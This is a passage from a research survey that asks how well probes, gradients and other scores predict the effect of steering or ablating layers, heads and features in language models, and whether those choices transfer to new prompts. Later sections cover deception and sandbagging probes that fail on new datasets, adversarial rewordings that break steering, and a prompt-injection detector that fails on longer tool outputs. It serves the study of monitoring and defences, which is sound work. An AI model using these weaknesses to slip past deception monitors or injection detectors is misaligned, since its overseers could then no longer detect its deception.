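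The theorem also treats the network as an unknown function, whereas an interpretability researcher usually has the weights and can compute the gradient. Trained networks may tend to use the directions along which their activations vary, in which case probes would often be right. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so only experiments can show how misleading probes are in practice.

### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

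To compare a probe with an intervention, Guo and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the output to a latent's score at the last token. The line's slope times the average edit to that score is the probe's predicted change in the output. They proved that the difference between this prediction and α always splits into three parts.

One part, which Guo and colleagues call the Stein residual, comes from curvature. Suppose an activation is near 0 on half of the prompts and near 10 on the rest, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the activation passes 5. A line fitted to these points has a slope of 0.1, but a small edit to the activation doesn't change the output on any prompt. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations, or if the activations are normally distributed.

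Some of the error also comes from omitted variables. Across natural prompts, many activations rise and fall together, but an intervention may change only one of them. If two activations are always equal and only the second affects the output, a probe on the first predicts an effect of 1 when the real effect is 0. The same error arises between token positions. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect from ablating a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, even if the ablation changes the output.

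The remaining part is the covariance between the edit and the gradient, which matters for ablations. Suppose a latent fires on one prompt in 100, with an activation of 10. The output depends on the latent only on that prompt, where it rises by 1 per unit of activation. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 10 on that prompt, or by 0.1 on average. Multiplying the latent's average activation (0.1) by the average gradient (0.01) gives 0.001, a hundred times too small. In steering, the edit is the same on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

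### How large is the gap?

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including naming capitals, simple arithmetic and indirect object identification, using an SAE at one layer of each model. They selected latents with 7,063 prompts and used a separate 1,755 prompts for all the gradients, interventions and estimates in the main comparisons. Luck in the selection data therefore can't explain the gaps they found.

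For latents chosen by the association test, α was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's coefficient. The latents with the largest probe coefficients were also tested, by steering along each one by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score. The effect of steering matched α almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.000 or 1.001 in each model, while the probe's coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large.

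They then ablated single latents and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change.

| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, but this does not mean it usually pointed the wrong way. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and a last-token probe predicts zero for any latent that never fires on the last token. They also left out ablations that had no effect. The gradient's advantage is real, but it would probably be smaller if the comparison included only nonzero predictions.

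Gradients are also less reliable for large edits. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a latent's highest observed activation, α still had the right sign in nearly every case. At five times that strength, the real effect usually differed from α by more than half of α's size. Large edits may also explain why Syed and colleagues found a much weaker match for patching, which replaces whole activations. Researchers who plan to steer strongly therefore need to test at that strength.

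The choice of score also changed which latent ranked first. In 28 comparisons across models and tasks, the latent with the largest α had the strongest steering effect 16 times. The association test, which limits false discoveries as Enkhbayar's knockoffs do, identified the strongest latent three times, and the probe's coefficient identified it once. So α was by far the best guide, but it still missed the strongest latent in 12 comparisons.

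Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten latents and ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by α had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients for every model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the association test in three of the four models, but smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their overall results. A large effect may also be unwanted, because α does not measure damage to the model's other abilities.

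### When every layer can be read

The same problem arises when choosing a layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, for five kinds of question with one-token answers. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering worked only in the later ones. A probe with access to thousands of activations can find a direction that separates almost any two groups, whether or not later layers respond to that direction.

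Billa proposes a score that needs no training, based on the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities in the way the model normally converts its final layer. The score is the share of prompts for which the right answer is the most likely token at that layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero for all five kinds of question up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

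The table shows how much steering raised the probability of a target answer at the layer chosen by each method.

| Question type | Best layer in a full search | Highest logit-lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Highest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
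| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

On arithmetic, the probe did almost as well as the full search, but it did badly on sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". The logit lens did well throughout, though hardly better than always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last. Its score for geography also depends on excluding the final layer, because the logit lens would otherwise select that layer, where steering has almost no effect.

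Depth also complicates the correlations. Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, logit-lens accuracy and steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the question type, but both rise with depth. After controlling for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.507, and for geography alone it was 0.37 and no longer significant. Even 0.507 may be too high, because the control assumes a linear trend. Two quantities that both stay flat and then climb steeply near the final layers would still be correlated after this control.

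Billa also asked which concepts can be steered at all. He built 25 matched families of questions with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and obtained steering results for up to 24 of them in each of five models. The highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91.

Part of that correlation comes from families where the lens detects nothing and steering has no effect. Among families with a peak lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these correlations was computed from 9 to 14 families. Steering can also fail on a concept that the lens reads fairly well. For odd and even numbers, the peak lens accuracy was 0.27, but steering had almost no effect because the steering vector did not point towards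 the word "odd".

The logit lens has an advantage here because Billa measured success as the probability of one token, and a vector added near the end of the network can raise that probability almost directly. The lens would lose this advantage with behaviours such as sycophancy, which, as Hundia and colleagues point out, have no single correct token whose probability it could track.

Steering at late layers does not always work either. In an informal experiment on OLMo-3-32B, which has 64 layers, a direction for concern about human welfare separated held-out examples with an accuracy of 1.000 at all five layers tested. Steering worked cleanly at layer 24, became unstable at high strengths at layer 32, and did almost nothing at layers 40 and 48. Since the accuracy was the same at every layer, using it to choose a layer would have meant choosing at random.

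One reason for such failures is that later layers can undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) used layer 9, where its probes were close to their most accurate, but reports that steering at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. The edit had the intended effect, but the effect faded within a few layers. Steering a range of layers together carried the effect through to the output, so a search over single layers would have missed the candidate that worked.

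A direction may also carry information that the model needs for something else. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) estimates that, in a medical language model, 88% of the signal separating two kinds of answer was shared with computation the task required. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On individual questions, the probe's confidence did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

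Researchers still use reading scores to decide where to steer. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes a method that uses each layer's steering vector as a classifier and steers only at layers where the vector's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, exceeds 0.7. The method computes this score on the data used to build the vector, so the score may be too high even as a measure of reading.

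### Are interpretable latents better for steering?

People often pick SAE latents because they are easy to understand. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe what activates a latent and then predict which new texts would activate it. A language model also scored steering by judging whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

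The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is better for steering about 65% of the time. That correlation is too weak to rely on. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it does not directly show which latent to choose within one.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing latents with a score that comes from intervening on each one. They amplify the latent and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with the selected latents scored 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.133 without selection and 0.233 with an earlier method. But they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, so some of the gain may be due to chance (the winner's curse).

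They also report that interpretability had no clear correlation with the improvement from this selection (−0.069), and conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents. This doesn't follow, because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. Correlating interpretability with the final steering scores would have been a better test.

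### The case for cheap proxies

A score is useful if it ranks the good layers near the top, even if it does not equal the effect of steering. Some measures of the activations that take little compute seem to do this fairly well.

LayerNavigator, by Sun and colleagues, scores each layer using the activations already computed for the steering vector. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) describes the score as the sum of two measures, one of how well the positive and negative examples separate and one of how consistently the individual pairs differ in the direction of the steering vector. Sun and colleagues report better alignment than with existing ways of choosing layers, but rewording the prompts can change which layers the method chooses.

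The discriminability index, d′, uses separation alone. The researcher projects every training example onto the steering direction and computes

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(average of the two variances).

If the groups average +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.65, d′ is 2/0.65, or about 3.1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used d′ to predict which of 36 multiple-choice datasets produce effective steering vectors. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues then used it to choose layers for five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B-IT in *Predictable Steering*. They later extended the test to two more models and to free text.

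In the extended study, the researchers either chose the layer with the highest d′ or tried the top three layers and kept the one that did best on validation questions. The table shows what share of the improvement from a full 110-run sweep each method achieved, as a median over behaviours and models.

| Task and source of the steering vector | Highest d′ (5 runs) | Best of top three (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
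| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some individual choices were bad, which the medians don't show. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised Llama's score from 0.36 to 0.48, while the full sweep found a layer that reached 0.80. For sycophancy in the same model, steering at the chosen layer scored 0.82, below the unsteered model's 0.86, though a difference of two questions out of 50 could be due to chance.

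Two features of the design made the test easier for the index to pass. Hundia and colleagues considered only layers 10 to 31, which excluded the early layers where Billa's probes performed well but steering failed. They also did not compare the index with always using one fixed layer, which did nearly as well as the logit lens in Billa's experiment. In addition, d′ measures separation on the same examples that defined the direction, so even two groups with no real difference would look somewhat separated along the line between their sample averages. Computing the index on held-out pairs would avoid this.

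Besides saving compute, the index has a statistical benefit. It chooses the layer without using validation answers, so those answers are used to compare only the five strengths at that layer instead of all 110 combinations of layer and strength. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, this cuts the winner's curse (the upward bias in the selected candidate's validation score) by more than half.

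Bhattarai and Alhanai's *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) provides the broadest support for such measures. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups, and compared this ratio with steering effects in six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. The correlation was 0.76. After controlling for the dataset, it was 0.74, or 0.56 when calculated from ranks. The controlled figures are more relevant to choosing a layer, because the researcher has already decided which behaviour to steer.

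They also generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a concept. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. This suggests that the measure works by detecting when the data give a poor estimate of the direction. But the artificial activations weren't fed into a network, so the experiment can't show whether a model would respond to a well-estimated direction.

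*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also finds strong steering more often at layers that score well on a geometric measure of alignment, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between the size of the separation and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours. The 2025 study used the raw difference between positive and negative examples, whereas d′ and Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio divide by the spread within each group. Two groups can differ greatly on average and still overlap if their examples are widely scattered, so the results may be compatible. The study also compared behaviours with one another, and a measure that can't predict which behaviours steer well might still rank the layers for a single behaviour.

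### Locating a fact and editing it

Even a score obtained by intervening can be a poor guide to a different intervention. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that where causal tracing locates a fact in a model does not predict which MLP layer's weights can be changed to edit that fact successfully. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which researchers corrupt the prompt and then restore activations one place at a time. Restoring an activation shows that information passing through that layer can recover the answer, but new weights at another layer may override that answer.

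The two interventions make different edits, so each has its own α in Guo and colleagues' terms. Similarly, a head may rank first by ablation because the model relies on its output, yet adding a steering vector there may have little effect. A researcher who wants to steer should therefore rank the candidates by the effect of steering them, or at least test a shortlist that way.

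## Do chosen layers, heads and features keep working when the prompts change?

If a researcher ranks layers by the effect of steering and then tests the best one on held-out prompts, the test measures how well that layer works on the source distribution. On a different population of prompts, the layer may stop working, or a new search may pick a different one.

A search on new prompts can pick a different layer without the original one failing, and the original can fail without the search picking a different one. If layers 13 and 14 are about equally good for steering, the search may pick layer 14 even though layer 13 works as well as before. It may also pick layer 13 again even though steering hardly works there on the new prompts, because it works even less well at the other layers. Measuring how much circuits overlap when prompts are paraphrased therefore shows only whether the search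 would choose differently, not whether the original choice still works.

### Layers under reworded questions

Le and Le tested both for layers. They steered five models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, towards six traits such as conscientiousness. For each trait, they used 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions to compute the steering vectors and 100 to test them. They computed the vectors in four ways: from the difference between group averages, from the main direction of variation in the activations (PCA), from the weights of a probe, and with a learned function that adapts the steering to each input. They used LayerNavigator, the score by Sun and colleagues that adds separation and consistency, to pick one layer for each.

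A program then searched for small changes to the words or spelling of each question that kept its meaning but made steering fail. It stopped once the probability of the desired answer fell below 0.3. The results therefore describe a worst case rather than the effect of ordinary typing errors. With the vector and layer unchanged, the search succeeded on 36% to 95% of test questions, depending on the model, trait and method.

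Steering didn't cause all of these failures. In the largest model, the average probability of the desired answer was 0.94 both with the PCA vector for conscientiousness and without steering. Rewording the prompts lowered it to 0.14. Since the vector had almost no effect with the original wording, most of that drop probably came from how the model itself responded to the new wording.

Another of Le and Le's measures avoids this problem by comparing the steered and unsteered model on the same reworded question. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference-of-averages vector for conscientiousness pushed the answer in the right direction on 97% of the original questions, but on only 52% of the reworded ones. In Qwen3-14B, the share for one PCA vector fell from 74% to 10%, so it mostly pushed answers to the reworded questions the wrong way. For many other vectors, the share was about 50% even before rewording.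 A vector that pushes towards "yes" whatever the question would produce that figure if "yes" expresses the trait in half of the questions.

Le and Le also conclude that rewording weakens steering on nearly every input, but this fits only two of the five models. Averaged over traits and methods, the effect shrank on 85% of questions in Llama-3.2-3B and 80% in Qwen3-14B. In the other three models, the average was 47% to 59%, close to the half expected if rewording raised or lowered the effect at random.

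They also reworded the training questions, recomputed the vectors and ran LayerNavigator again to see whether new data would have led to another layer. Their abstract gives the largest move as 17 positions, but the full results include average moves of 20 and 21. The median across the 120 combinations of model, trait and method was about four positions. PCA vectors accounted for 16 of the 27 moves of ten or more.

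They also steered at every layer to find which one worked best. In Llama-3.2-3B, LayerNavigator's choice was within two layers of the best on the original questions and up to 15 layers away on the reworded ones. In the largest model, its choice was up to 35 layers away even on the original questions, so rewording can't explain all of its errors.

However, choosing a layer far from the best one may barely reduce performance. If steering works badly at every layer on the reworded text, the best layer is only slightly better than the others. This seems to be true of the adaptive method. Its performance on reworded text varied little from layer to layer, though its chosen layer was up to 33 positions from the best.

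Vectors computed from the reworded training questions did somewhat better on reworded test questions than the old vectors did, mainly for PCA and the difference of averages in the medium-sized and large models. The improvement appeared at the same layers, so part of the original loss must have come from the old vectors' direction.

### Vectors that push some prompts the wrong way

Researchers knew that steering vectors were unreliable before anyone searched for harmful wordings. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that vectors with a good average effect can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For some behaviours, steering hardly worked. The vectors also generalised poorly to changed prompts, such as those with a different system prompt (the standing instructions given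 to the model).

Variation between inputs can by itself make a vector fail on new prompts. The average effect is

Σ_g p_g × e_g,

where p_g is the share of prompts of type g and e_g is the effect on that type. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 1 on 70% of prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other 30%. The average effect is 0.4. In a population split equally between the two types, it is zero, even though the vector does exactly the same to each type as before. More held-out prompts from the first population would only give a more precise estimate of 0.4.

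*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for the cause of unreliable steering in the training pairs. Besides the separation measure d′, it uses the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the finished vector. Steering tends to be more reliable when these similarities are high, meaning that the differences point in similar directions. Low similarities mean that the vector averages differences pointing in many directions, so it probably depends more on which prompts were used to build it. The thesis concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours.

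It also compares vectors for the same behaviours computed from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard with the others. An unlucky prompt format is therefore unlikely to explain why some behaviours are hard to steer. But these comparisons are between behaviours, so a behaviour whose training pairs agree closely might still resist steering under a new system prompt.

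### Copying a head's activation into another prompt

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports the most negative result about attention heads. Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each kind, Quirke selected heads whose ablation damaged answers on that kind of task more than answers on the others. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads' activations. In eight cases, restoring those activations at the prompt's tokens also repaired at least 80% of the damage from ablation.

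Quirke then copied each head's activation from a prompt that asked for one operation, such as addition, into a prompt that asked for another, such as subtraction. If the head carries the instruction to add, the model's output should move towards the sum. None of the eight cases passed this test. In five, the score of the first prompt's answer either fell or barely changed.

In the other three, the scores changed, but no more specifically than in the control tests. For clock times in Qwen, copying from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. Copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338 nats. The head carried some information about its prompt, but apparently not which operation the prompt asked for.

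Copying a head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem is a harder test than most uses of a chosen head require. A head may be necessary for every new subtraction problem even if its activation from an addition problem is useless in them. The result is therefore evidence against copying activations between prompts, but only weak evidence about ablating the same heads on new prompts. Quirke used fixed templates with 25 items per kind of task and left other templates for later work.

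The method may also miss some successful transfers, because the copied head activations had to override a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite task. Quirke tested this kind of override with a function vector, an average activation known to carry a task. Adding the vector to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same vector never succeeded when the prompt asked for the opposite task. Quirke overrode the request in a small model trained for the purpose, though only in one of three training runs. The full transfer test covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task.

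### Heads that carried over

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, tested more directly whether the same heads matter on other datasets. They showed models eight labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one. A task-recognition head pushes the model towards the set of possible labels. A task-learning head favours the right label over the wrong ones. For a head with output a, the scores are

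recognition = ‖Pa‖,

learning = (average over wrong labels w′ of a · (w* − w′)) / ‖Pa‖,

where w* and w′ are the vectors the model uses to score the right label and a wrong one, and P projects onto the space that the label vectors span.

Yang and colleagues ranked the heads on 50 prompts from each of seven datasets, then compared the top 3% between all 21 pairs of datasets. Recognition heads overlapped more than learning heads, and their full rankings were also more similar. Two random sets of that size would overlap with a Jaccard index of about 0.015.

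The recognition heads also kept their effect on other data. In three Llama models, ablating heads chosen on one set of film reviews brought accuracy close to zero on a second set of reviews and on two datasets about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell less on two further datasets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as a dataset where accuracy fell close to zero, so the labels can't explain the whole difference.

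However, when Yang and colleagues kept the same texts but replaced labels such as "negative" and "positive" with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, ablating the recognition heads had little effect. Evidently not every change of label does this, since the heads chosen on film reviews had worked in another task with the labels "true" and "false".

The evidence on learning heads shows only that different datasets would select different heads. The ablation test on other datasets covered only recognition heads, so learning heads chosen on one dataset may still work on others. The overlap comparison also has no baseline from repeated rankings within one dataset, and with 50 prompts per ranking, some of the differences may be due to chance. For comparison, repeated circuit searches in Pythia overlapped only slightly more within one vocabulary than between vocabularies.

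*Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement. Song and colleagues studied a model that turns text into vectors for document search. Some questions need two searches. For example, to identify somebody's grandmother, the system may first need a document that names the father. They looked for heads that attend from the question to the phrase linking the two documents. In layer 23, the same eight of 32 heads ranked highest on two question-answering datasets, 2Wiki and MuSiQue. Two random sets of eight would match about once in ten million tries.

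The heads chosen on 2Wiki were also useful on two other datasets. When Song and colleagues replaced the phrases these heads picked out with the whole preceding document, the share of relevant documents retrieved fell by 9.7 percentage points on MuSiQue and 8.4 on HotpotQA, compared with 18.0 on 2Wiki. But they looked at results from all three datasets when they settled on layer 23 and eight heads, so MuSiQue and HotpotQA weren't entirely new. They also only read the heads' attention, which doesn't show what intervening on those heads would do.

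*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports much weaker results from reading attention. Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker, a detector for hidden instructions in text that a model reads, such as an email. Its developers selected heads once on synthetic data and reported that the detector worked on other datasets without retraining. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools, Kawasaki and Lee found that the detector did little better than guessing for most model families, though their sample was small, at 51 cases.

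For each selected head, the detector computes

attention to the user's task / (attention to the task + attention to the data),

and treats a low average as a sign of an attack. Long outputs from tools can lower this ratio with no attack present. If attention were spread evenly, a task of 50 tokens would score 0.5 beside 50 tokens of data and 0.05 beside 950. The heads may still respond to hidden instructions, but the length of the data can obscure the response. Kawasaki and Lee improved detection with a classifier that weights all the heads, yet it still transferred poorly to AgentDojo when they trained it on other datasets.

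### Probes on unfamiliar data

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose each probe's layer without looking at the new datasets. For each of three behaviours, they ran five-fold cross-validation on the training data at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the earliest layer with the best score. At that layer, they then trained five probes that differed in how they computed the direction and combined the tokens.

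The score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of the behaviour above a random example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of scores across the five probes.

| Behaviour and chosen layer | Held-out examples like the training data | New dataset | Score on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, layer 12 | 0.948–1.000 | AI Liar | 0.818–0.992 |
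| Deception, layer 12 | 0.948–1.000 | Roleplaying | 0.554–0.706 |
| High-stakes situations, layer 20 | 0.885–0.996 | Real conversations | 0.686–0.774 |
| Sycophancy, layer 19 | 0.928–0.976 | Mathematics | 0.802–0.879 |

Scores fell most where the form of the examples changed most. In the deception training data, the same sentence appears after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. AI Liar also keeps the answer the same and changes only the context, while in Roleplaying the honest and deceptive answers differ. The mathematics examples use the same template as the sycophancy examples. The high-stakes probes were trained on single messages and then tested on whole conversations.

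The training data could hardly have shown which layer would do best on Roleplaying. Every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 on deception, and layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000. Three of the five probes also scored 1.000 on held-out examples similar to their training data, but between 0.654 and 0.706 on Roleplaying.

Model size is probably only a small part of why Bajwa and Poesio scored lower than two other groups, which reached about 0.96 on Roleplaying and on the real conversations with 70-billion-parameter models. Bajwa and Poesio suggest, based on those results, that a larger model would have done better. But when one of those groups tested the same probe on several models, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised its score only from 0.887 to 0.916.

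They also chose five neighbouring layers to steer, based on the effect on training transcripts. On new data, they measured how far steering moved the model's judgement of an honest transcript towards its judgement of a deceptive one. How well a probe detected a behaviour in a new dataset did not predict how well steering worked there. With the difference-of-averages direction at double strength, steering moved the judgement about 5% of the way on AI Liar, where a probe of the same type had scored 0.992, and 35% of the way on Roleplaying, where that probe had scored 0.654.

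Whether a direction keeps working also depends on which outcome is measured. For high-stakes situations, the same type of direction moved the model's judgement of real conversations by more than the full distance, but hardly changed its replies. A language model rated how seriously the replies treated the situation, and the average rating rose from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10, compared with a rise from 4.08 to 7.54 on prompts like the training data. Each average covers only 24 replies.

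*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) traces part of the problem to the probe's direction. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on Roleplaying at layer 15 of the same model and tested them on three other datasets. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, they scored 0.606. Probes trained on sandbagging examples at the same layer scored 0.869 on held-out examples. The layer therefore contained the information, but the Roleplaying probes had learned a poor direction for detecting it.

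Yoo and Skapars then described the activations by 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. One search used labelled examples from each new dataset to pick a small set of components, 8 to 15 on average, while still fitting the probe's weights on Roleplaying. This greatly improved transfer, but it needs labels that a researcher may not have. The alternative used no new data. They gave a language model Roleplaying examples for each component and had it describe the contrast between them and rate how general that contrast seemed. They kept the 19 components with the highest rating.

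| New dataset | All activations | 19 components rated as general | Components chosen with new labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Keeping only the components that the Roleplaying probe weighted most heavily did no better than using all the activations. Those components seem to have been the most closely tied to Roleplaying.

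This is good evidence that choosing components can help, though it covers only one model, one source dataset and one layer. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15, which earlier work had found best across datasets, so they did not test whether a layer chosen on Roleplaying alone would transfer. Their components are the closest equivalent to chosen features in these studies, none of which tested whether selected SAE latents keep working on new prompts.

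### What did the successful choices have in common?

The heads that carried over between datasets performed a task the datasets shared, such as recognising the possible labels or finding a linking phrase. Learning heads, which match particular texts to particular labels, varied more between datasets. Probe performance dropped least when the new examples had the same form as the training data. Both patterns are plausible, but the studies differ in models, tasks and measures of success, and none varied the shared task and the form of the examples separately.

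Attention Tracker is an exception. Telling a user's request from other text is a general task, yet the heads selected for it failed when the text became much longer. A shared task may not be enough for heads to keep working if the score also depends on the format.

Whether a choice transfers to new prompts may also depend on the kind of intervention. Ablating a head requires only the right location, but steering also requires a direction that has the same effect on the new prompts. Yang and colleagues' success with ablation is therefore little reason to expect that a vector added at the same heads would transfer.

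### Was the location wrong, or the direction?

When a steering vector or probe fails on new prompts, the researcher can separate the two causes by comparing three scores on those prompts. Let E(ℓ, v) be the performance of direction v at layer ℓ. Write ℓ₀ and v₀ for the old choice, v₁ for a direction newly fitted at the old layer, and ℓ* and v* for the best layer and its newly fitted direction. Then

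E(ℓ*, v*) − E(ℓ₀, v₀) = [E(ℓ*, v*) − E(ℓ₀, v₁)] + [E(ℓ₀, v₁) − E(ℓ₀, v₀)].

The first bracket is the cost of staying at the old layer, and the second is the cost of keeping the old direction.

In Yoo and Skapars' sandbagging results, the loss due to the direction was 0.869 − 0.606, or about 0.26. They used one layer, so the loss due to the location is unknown. Bajwa and Poesio measured only E(ℓ₀, v₀) on their new datasets, so the poor score on Roleplaying could come from the layer, the direction or both. Quirke's failed transfers are similarly ambiguous, because another head might have performed the operation.

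Le and Le steered with old and new vectors at every layer, which is enough to estimate how much performance is lost by keeping the old layer and how much by keeping the old vector. However, their tables report the layer errors as distances, so a reader can't tell how much each error reduced performance. Both losses can also be small when steering fails, as the adaptive method's flat curves suggest. In that case, no other single layer or newly fitted direction of the same type would have helped much.

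## Can data from one distribution give an honest estimate for another?

A researcher needs scores on the new prompts to tell how much of the drop in performance comes from reusing the old layer and how much from reusing the old direction. Someone who has only source prompts has to predict those scores, and even a test on held-out source prompts can give a badly wrong prediction.

### Three parts of a winning score

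Suppose candidate i's observed score on the source prompts is

s̄ᵢ = m + gᵢ + pᵢ + eᵢ,

where m is the average accuracy of all candidates. The general merit gᵢ stays with the candidate on every distribution. The peculiar part pᵢ is an advantage or handicap that exists only on the source distribution, and eᵢ is sampling noise. On held-out source prompts, fresh noise replaces eᵢ. On the target distribution, a new peculiar part replaces pᵢ as well.

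The researcher sees only the sum, so picking the highest score favours candidates for which all three parts are high. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, each part's share of the winner's lead over m equals, on average, its share of the total variance. For general merit,

E[gᵢ | s̄ᵢ] = (s̄ᵢ − m) × Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(p) + Var(e)).

In an invented example, 32 independent layers have an average accuracy of 0.70. The standard deviations are 0.03 for general merit, 0.04 for the peculiar part and 0.03 for noise, with the noise being about what 230 prompts would give. The total variance is 0.0034, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.058. The largest of 32 normal draws is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed score is about 0.121 above the average.

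| Part | Variance | Share of variance | Contribution to the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General merit | 0.0009 | 26% | 0.032 |
| Peculiar to the source | 0.0016 | 47% | 0.057 |
| Sampling noise | 0.0009 | 26% | 0.032 |

The winner therefore shows an accuracy of about 0.82 in the sweep. It scores about 0.79 on held-out source prompts, which remove only the noise, and about 0.73 on a new distribution. With 385 held-out source prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.83. This interval is correct for the source distribution, but it excludes the accuracy of about 0.73 on the new one.

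Adding more source prompts barely helps. With an unlimited number, the noise disappears and the researcher always finds the best layer for the source, but that layer still averages only 0.737 on the target. If the parts peculiar to the target are as large as those peculiar to the source, the best layer for the target averages about 0.80.

These figures assume that the target is as hard as the source on average, and that a layer's peculiar parts on the two distributions are uncorrelated. If their correlation were 0.5, the winning layer would average 0.76 on the target. If it were −0.56, the winning layer would be no better than a layer picked at random. A researcher can't estimate this correlation from the source data alone and would have to run the same sweep on at least one other distribution.

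### Reweighting the source prompts

If the target differs from the source only in how often certain kinds of prompt occur, a researcher can correct for the difference. Suppose steering at layer A works on 90% of short prompts and 60% of long ones, while steering at layer B works on 75% of both. If 80% of the source prompts are short, layer A scores 84% on the source and layer B scores 75%. If only 20% of the target prompts are short, layer A scores 66% on the target and layer B still scores 75%, so layer B is the better choice there.

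The correction gives each source prompt x the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

where p_T and p_S are the frequencies of such prompts in the target and the source. Here that is 0.25 for short prompts and 4 for long ones. Layer A's weighted score is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.60 = 0.66, which is its true accuracy on the target. The researcher needs some target prompts to estimate the weights, but doesn't need to run or grade the intervention on them.

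Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The weighted average of n prompts is about as precise as an ordinary average of n/E[w²] prompts. In this example, 200 source prompts count as 62, so the standard error nearly doubles. Reweighting all 32 layers and picking the best again therefore leads to a larger winner's curse.

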